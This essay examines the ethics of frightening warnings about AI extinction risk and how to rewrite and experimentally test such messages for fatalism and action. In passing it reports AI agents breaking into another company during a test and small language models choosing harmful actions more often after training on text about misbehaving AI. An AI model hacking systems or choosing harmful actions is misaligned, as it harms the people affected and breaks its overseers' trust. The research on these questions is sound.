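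Specialists in medical ethics have disagreed about fear campaigns for decades. In a 2016 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild recount that some of the first to consider these campaigns in the 1980s thought fear could increase people's autonomy. By the turn of the century most of them rejected it, partly because campaigns about AIDS could stigmatise people with the disease. Bayer and Fairchild think health authorities may make people understand a risk "in their guts", as long as they consider the burden on vulnerable groups. Gerard Hastings and colleagues were more doubtful in a 2004 article, warning that researchers can learn little from laboratory experiments about fear's wider effects, such as the anxiety it may cause in people who were never the target.

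Bayer and Fairchild's argument applies less well to extinction by AI than to smoking. Tobacco kills up to half of the people who keep using it, and no serious scientist disputes that it is deadly, so a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet makes smokers feel a danger that researchers have already established. Experts differ enormously about extinction by AI, yet a gruesome film about it would make viewers feel sure of it. A warning should leave people more room to doubt a danger when there is less agreement about it.

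A leaflet and a video could both frighten the same reader about AI. The leaflet reports that OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, explains why some researchers expect worse, and says who disagrees, so readers can check its reasons or reject them. The video shows an empty playground and a clock counting down to 2030, with a button that says "Sign before it's too late". It gives viewers nothing to check, and the countdown pressures them to act before they have thought about it.

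A message isn't manipulative just because it's vivid. A story about one victim can show readers what a statistic means. The writer should be willing to print the statistic beside the story.

### What alarm can do to people

Cantrill's own experience shows how hard it is to take back a warning. As first-year university students, Cantrill and some friends went into a crowded computer room just before final exams and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran. When the pranksters said they had made it up, some people didn't believe them, and others had already lost their work. Cantrill concludes that experts hold the public's trust and should be most careful when they raise an alarm.

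The comparison is unfair to Hubinger in one important way, because the students knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger believes the warning. Cantrill also credits Coxon with the 10% figure, which only Hubinger gave. But the story is a good argument for care, because a sincere warning that turns out to be wrong can be as hard to withdraw as a prank.

There is little evidence on whether warnings about AI cause lasting anxiety or hopelessness. Forlini wrote that doomsday posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", but this is a reporter's impression. Some Americans tell pollsters that AI scares them, but that doesn't establish that they feel lasting distress.

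Research on other dangers gives some reason for concern. In a 2021 survey about climate change of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed" and more than 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Alison Holman and colleagues found more acute stress among people who followed six or more hours of coverage a day than among people who were at or near the scene. Neither survey can establish cause, since anxious people may seek out alarming news. Young climate activists may also be distressed by the climate itself rather than by what anyone says about it.

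Fear can also make people avoid a subject. Gowers put off thinking about extinction by AI for fear of the duties that might follow. Gowers says that in some circles it is not extreme to believe there is a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years. Someone who came to believe this would have to ask whether they were doing enough for a one-year-old grandson. Gowers had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason. Such avoidance does little harm if it lasts a few months, but some readers may never return to the subject.

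A few threats and attacks have involved people worried about AI, though almost all of the millions of people who have heard that AI might kill everyone have harmed nobody. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI, which said it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man and said he was carrying a document that warned of the danger AI posed to humanity. A charge isn't a conviction, and neither case shows that a particular speech or article led anyone to act.

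Still, a writer who tells a large audience that named people are gambling with its children's lives should consider how the least stable reader might react. It is enough to name the company, the decision and the officials who can change it, without saying where any executive lives. The warning can also ask for something lawful and reject violence outright.

Warnings might affect AI itself, because developers train models on public text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models and had them choose between safe and harmful actions. The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained with most writing about AI removed. Adding millions of documents about misbehaving AI to the ordinary model's training data raised its rate to 51%, but made no difference on questions those documents didn't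 cover. After the further training that makes models safe and helpful, the model trained on the added documents did better than the ordinary one, though some other ways of adding such documents had lasting bad effects. Adding documents about well-behaved AI instead cut the original 45% to 9%. Developers can therefore do much more about this problem by choosing training data than the public could by keeping quiet.

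### The duty to warn, and the harm of false reassurance

Silence and reassurance can hurt people too. By late March 2009, months of small tremors had frightened residents of the Italian city of L'Aquila. On 31 March, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, said on television that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, which was scientifically wrong. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that some of the dead had stayed indoors that night because officials had reassured them, although their families had always gone outside after a tremor. A court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court later cleared the scientists and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, but shortened his sentence.

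Confident warnings can also do harm. In January 2015 New York City closed its roads and public transport because forecasters had predicted up to three feet of snow, but less than a foot fell. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating the Value and Values of Science* reports that the radio host Rush Limbaugh used the mistake to mock climate models, and that the head of the National Weather Service said the service needed to communicate uncertainty better. The forecasters and De Bernardinis made opposite predictions, but neither told the public enough about how wrong they might be.

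An expert who knows of a serious danger that others can't see has a stronger duty to speak than someone repeating the news. In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology), Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people make decisions, argues that experts owe decision-makers a candid account of what they do and don't know. Experts who sound too confident mislead people, but if they hesitate too much, people listen instead to others who overstate their claims.

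By that standard, some people in AI may be saying too little. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Coxon is only one witness, though MIRI says much the same about staff at other organisations. Soares recalls a dinner where the other guests would tell an elected official only that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry. Anyone who tones down a warning to seem reasonable is also choosing effect over honesty. Other AI workers have spoken openly. Maxwell reports that more than 1,300 signed a letter in July 2026 urging the American government to develop ways to deliberately slow the most autonomous AI.

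The duty to warn doesn't include a right to exaggerate. A campaigner could use Gowers's sum to argue that saving eight million lives justifies a small lie, and anyone who fears a catastrophe could make the same argument, whether they expect a plague, an asteroid strike or the end of the world. If they all exaggerated, the public couldn't tell which warnings to believe, and true warnings would save fewer people.

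### Ask the same questions of alarm and reassurance

A writer who would reject a frightening message for one of these faults should reject a calming message for it too.

| Question | An alarming message that fails | A calming message that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the writer believe it? | "We'll all be dead by 2030", from someone who puts the chance at 5% | "We have this under control", from an executive who says otherwise in private |
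| Would readers object if they knew its purpose? | A leaflet about jobs that secretly recruits for a halt to AI research | A leaflet about responsible AI from a company trying to defeat a safety law |
| Can readers tell a measurement from a guess? | "There is a 10% chance of extinction" | "There is no chance of extinction" |
| Does it give readers a reason they could check? | An empty playground and a countdown | "People have always been afraid of new technology" |
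| What happens to people who believe it if it's wrong? | They spend years afraid, or give up plans they valued | They don't ask for safeguards while there is still time |
| Would the writer call it fair if an opponent did the same? | A single tragedy, with no mention of how rare it is | A single cured patient, with no mention of how rare that is |

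## Rewrite a warning and test it

Jacob Coxon's thread is a good warning to practise on. It reached an enormous audience but, as Forlini complained, left readers unsure what to do. NDTV quoted most of it. Its best-known claim is that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". That sentence describes people as building AI and believing it could kill us, but the AI itself would do the killing.

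Late in the thread, Coxon did briefly mention one remedy, writing that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI. Coxon also urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions, but made no request of other readers, such as nurses or truck drivers.

### Four versions of one claim

The versions below are illustrations, and nobody has tested them.

| Who acts | Remedy | Text |
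|---|---|---|
| AI | No | "AI's makers think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Jacob Coxon, who has resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon expects that AI will soon gain the power to hack anything. He announced his resignation on 8 September in a thread of seven posts on the social network X, and gave several interviews to news organisations about it on the same day." |
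| People | No | "AI's makers think they could get everyone killed by the end of the decade, according to Jacob Coxon, who has resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon expects that companies will soon give AI the power to hack anything. He announced his resignation on 8 September in a thread of seven posts on the social network X, and gave several interviews to news organisations about it on the same day." |
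| AI | Yes | "AI's makers think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Jacob Coxon, who has resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon expects that AI will soon gain the power to hack anything. He says preventing a global race may take a temporary ban on making AI more capable. If enough voters ask together, Congress could pass one and press other countries to join." |
| People | Yes | "AI's makers think they could get everyone killed by the end of the decade, according to Jacob Coxon, who has resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon expects that companies will soon give AI the power to hack anything. He says preventing a global race may take a temporary ban on making AI more capable. If enough voters ask together, Congress could pass one and press other countries to join." |

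All four versions give the same source, deadline and likelihood ("could"), and each is 68 or 70 words long. The two versions without a remedy end with a dull fact so that they are no shorter than the others. A more interesting fact would spoil the comparison. For example, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested. Including that only in these two would make him more believable there, and a tester might mistake the effect of his sacrifice for the effect of leaving out the remedy.

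The first version is the easiest to picture, and it prepares readers for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. But in this version AI "gains" its power the way a storm gains strength, with no mention of anyone who could choose differently.

The second version makes companies responsible for that power. However, readers could take "they could get everyone killed" to mean that companies will use AI as a weapon, when Coxon's fear is that they will build something they can't control. The second version also doesn't explain why companies would take such a risk. Gizmodo identified the race between them as the main point of Coxon's message. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. A published warning should add a sentence such as "Each company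 fears that a rival will get there first."

With a remedy, the version in which AI acts no longer suggests that the outcome is settled. But it describes what AI will do and then proposes a ban on something companies do, so readers have to connect the two themselves. In the fourth version the remedy follows naturally, because companies are giving AI this power and Congress could forbid it. That version is probably the best of the four for a campaign, but it is also the most political, and people who distrust Congress more than they distrust AI companies may reject it.

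The sample remedy names a ban and mentions other countries because of findings from focus groups by Engagious. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

None of the four versions includes a probability, because Coxon didn't give one. A published version should include an estimate and show how much experts disagree. In a test, every version would have to include the same estimate.

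### Set up the comparison

A computer should assign each participant at random to one of the four versions or to a control group. With enough people, the groups will be similar in age, politics and how worried they already were, so any clear difference afterwards probably comes from the texts.

The control group should also read something. In the FrameWorks Institute's experiments, it went straight to the questions, so its members had more time and patience left than everyone else. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which tested climate messages in 63 countries, the control group read a literary passage. Length still complicated the results, because the approaches that appeared to reduce tree planting were also the ones that took longest to complete. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other approaches seemed to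 increase planting. In a test of the AI warnings, the control group could read a 70-word notice about a library's new opening hours.

Each version needs several wordings, because a test with only one would measure the effect of that particular text more than the effect of the framing. A second pair of openings might be "AI may end all human life" and "AI companies may end all human life". Ten such sets, each written in all four forms, would make 40 texts. If there are too many candidates, the best-and-worst method (MaxDiff) that Trippenbach and colleagues used can narrow them down cheaply, as long as the tester keeps or drops each set as a whole.

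The tester also has to check that readers noticed the difference in framing. After the main questions, the tester can ask them whether the text described AI as gaining power or companies as giving it power, and whether it mentioned anything governments could do. If both groups answer the first of these questions the same way, finding no effect of framing would only show that the difference was too subtle to notice.

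Discarding people who fail such checks can undo the random assignment. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. For the articles on language models, this removed 25 of the 200 people who read the human-like wording and 38 of the 200 who read the plainer wording. That difference could be due to chance. But if one version is harder to follow, discarding the people who misunderstood it leaves a more attentive group to compare with the other. It is safer to test attention before assigning anyone to a version, and then to analyse everyone's answers.

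### How many people it takes

The main effect of framing is the average difference it makes. The tester measures it by comparing everyone who read a warning in which AI acts to everyone who read one in which people act, whether or not the warning included a remedy. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the 5% significance level, the tester needs 392 people on each side, or 784 in all. The tester can also measure the main effect of the remedy with the same 784 people, because each person counts in both comparisons.

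A campaigner may be more interested in whether the remedy changes the effect of the framing, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose that describing AI rather than people as the actor raises fatalism by 0.25 standard deviations when the warning includes no remedy, but by only 0.05 when it includes one. The interaction is the difference, 0.20 standard deviations.

Subtracting one uncertain difference from another gives a less certain result. With *n* people reading each version, the standard error is √(1 ÷ *n*) for a main effect and √(4 ÷ *n*), or twice as large, for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many people.

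| What the test should detect | People per version | People in all |
|---|---|---|
| A main effect of 0.2 | 196 | 784 |
| An interaction of 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 |
| An interaction of 0.1 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

These totals leave out the control group. In the middle row, a control group of 784 people brings the total to 3,920. If a third of participants don't come back for the follow-up, the tester needs 5,880 at the start to have 3,920 at the end. The totals also assume that all the wordings of a version work about equally well. If they don't, adding wordings will help more than adding people.

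By the same arithmetic, the Dr. A.I. experiment by Petersen and Almor, with 122 people, could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. The main comparison by Hou and colleagues, with 718 people, could detect effects down to about 0.21 standard deviations. The real effect of changing who acts in a sentence may well be smaller than that. A campaign that can't afford thousands of participants should skip testing the interaction and compare the two versions it would be most willing to publish, with at least 392 people reading each.

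Measuring real actions requires even larger samples, because few people take them. If 5% of readers contact their representative after a warning without a remedy and 7% do after one with a remedy, detecting that difference takes about 4,400 people. The test should therefore measure a small action. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* cites an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people take part in grassroots climate activism. At that rate, a sample of 3,136 would probably contain no activists.

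### What to measure

| Outcome | Example of a question or measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of understanding | "True or false: the text says that AI will certainly kill everyone." |
| Perceived risk | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade?" |
| Blame | "If AI caused a disaster, how responsible would each of these be, from 1 to 100?" (the AI, the company, the government, the user) |
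| Collective efficacy | "If people like me act together, we can get governments to control AI." |
| Fatalism | "Whatever governments do, people will lose control of AI." |
| Distress | "In the past week, how often have you found it hard to stop worrying about AI?" |
| Policy support | "Do you support a temporary ban on making AI more capable, even if it delays new medicines?" |
| Real action | Whether the participant sends a message to a representative |

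Small choices in the questions affect what the answers can show. Hoes and Gilardi first asked how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing various harms. They then realised that the answers might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in later experiments. For blame, a rating is more informative than the ranking Hou and colleagues used, because a ranking can't show that a text made readers blame everybody more. FrameWorks reminded people that some of its policies might raise taxes, which makes people less likely to agree automatically. The question about the ban mentions delayed medicines for the same reason.

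Measuring collective efficacy may take more than one question. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* distinguishes people's confidence that they can take part in politics, that the government will respond, and that the action would work. A reader who is sure that a ban would work but that Congress will never pass one needs a different revision from a reader who is sure that Congress will pass a ban but that it won't work.

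Participants should answer the questions on fatalism and collective efficacy before they see the policy question and the chance to send a message. Asking about a ban tells people in the no-remedy groups that a ban is possible, which could make them less fatalistic. The distress question covers the past week, so participants should answer it before reading the text and again in the follow-up. Immediately after reading, they can say how upset they feel.

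Everyone, including the control group, should get the same chance to act. Testers can't predict from climate research whether fear will increase or reduce effort. Gloomy messages appeared to reduce tree planting, but *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification* reports some evidence that a similar message made people more willing to exert effort.

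Testing three effects (framing, remedy and their interaction) on eight outcomes makes 24 comparisons. At the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if none of the versions had any effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests. A campaigner could register two main outcomes, such as fatalism and messages sent, and treat the others as clues.

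About four weeks later, participants should answer the same questions again. The tester should check that similar numbers return from each group, since a very distressing version might cause more people to drop out. After the follow-up, everyone should receive the remedy and the range of expert estimates, because some will have read a frightening claim without either.

### When concern and fatalism rise together

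The results in this table are invented. Each group has 784 people, and concern and fatalism are scored from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25.

| Group | Concern | Fatalism | Sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 40 | 4% |
| AI acts, no remedy | 62 | 50 | 4% |
| People act, no remedy | 59 | 44 | 5% |
| AI acts, remedy | 60 | 42 | 7% |
| People act, remedy | 58 | 41 | 8% |

A campaigner who had measured only concern would publish the first version, because it raised concern by 12 points, more than any other. But it also raised fatalism by 10 points. Someone who thinks "This is terrifying and nobody can stop it" scores high on both scales. People who read this version sent no more messages than people who had read about a library.

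The campaigner can avoid arguing over such a result by setting a limit before seeing the data, for example by publishing a version only if the test rules out a rise in fatalism of more than 5 points. With groups of this size, the difference between two averages is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way. The second version fails because its 4-point rise could be as high as 6.5. Both versions with a remedy pass because their rises could be at most 4.5 and 3.5 points.

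The test doesn't show which of those two warnings works better. They differ by 2 points on concern and by 1 percentage point on messages sent, and chance could easily produce either gap. The campaigner should choose the one that describes the danger more accurately, or combine them by saying that companies are building AI they may be unable to stop.

A version can also pass because readers misunderstood it. For example, they may be less fatalistic because they think Congress has already enacted the ban. The accuracy questions should reveal this mistake, and the campaigner should then rewrite the text. If no version passes, it makes sense to try a different remedy before a milder threat.

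The follow-up could change the decision. Suppose that four weeks later, readers of the first version have fallen back to 52 on concern but are still at 47 on fatalism. They would then be barely more worried than the control group but much more hopeless.

Averages can also hide that a message backfires with some readers. In the climate experiment, the gloomy message seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who began with low or moderate belief in climate change. A campaigner who needs sceptics' votes should ask participants about their views before they read anything, and recruit enough sceptics to analyse separately.

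### Signs of failure after publication

Participants in a test read the whole text, but many people will see only a headline. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) put the threat in its headline and left out the ban. It also turned Coxon's claim about what AI's builders believe into a warning about what AI could do. The headline named Anthropic only as Coxon's former employer, and Coxon's accusation that the companies were gambling with people's lives appeared in the line underneath.

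A writer can make the remedy harder to drop by putting it in the same sentence as the threat: "Congress should temporarily ban companies from making AI more capable, because the people building it think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade." The writer can then count how many of the first twenty headlines mention a ban. If hardly any do, a follow-up post should begin with the ban.

News reports can also change the details of a warning. NDTV wrote that Coxon had left Anthropic after three years there, but the post it quoted said he had spent those years at two companies. PBS reported that "some" people working on AI held the belief, a more cautious claim than Coxon's. The writer of a warning should ask for corrections to factual errors on the first day, before other outlets copy them.

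Another bad sign is if people stop discussing what the companies are doing and talk instead about what "AI" wants, or about the person who gave the warning. Gizmodo's headline, for example, called Coxon an "AI doomlord". If most replies are about the messenger's character, someone else could give the next statement and begin with the decision that Congress faces.

Wide sharing of a warning can hide the fact that nobody is acting on it. Coxon's thread reached far more people than a similar 2024 resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI, which drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg warns that this greater reach doesn't make Coxon more credible. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it, whether it is true or false.

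A better measure is how many people take the requested action. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* separately measured people's intentions to share news articles and to share petitions, and a campaigner can make the same distinction by giving the request its own link. If shares of the warning double but the number of messages to Congress stays the same, the warning is spreading fear without prompting more people to act.

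Politicians' reactions need similar care. Within about two days of the thread, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Cruz's remark shows that the warning reached him, but it doesn't commit him to anything. A campaigner should record what each politician promised to do and by when, then check whether a bill, hearing or vote followed.
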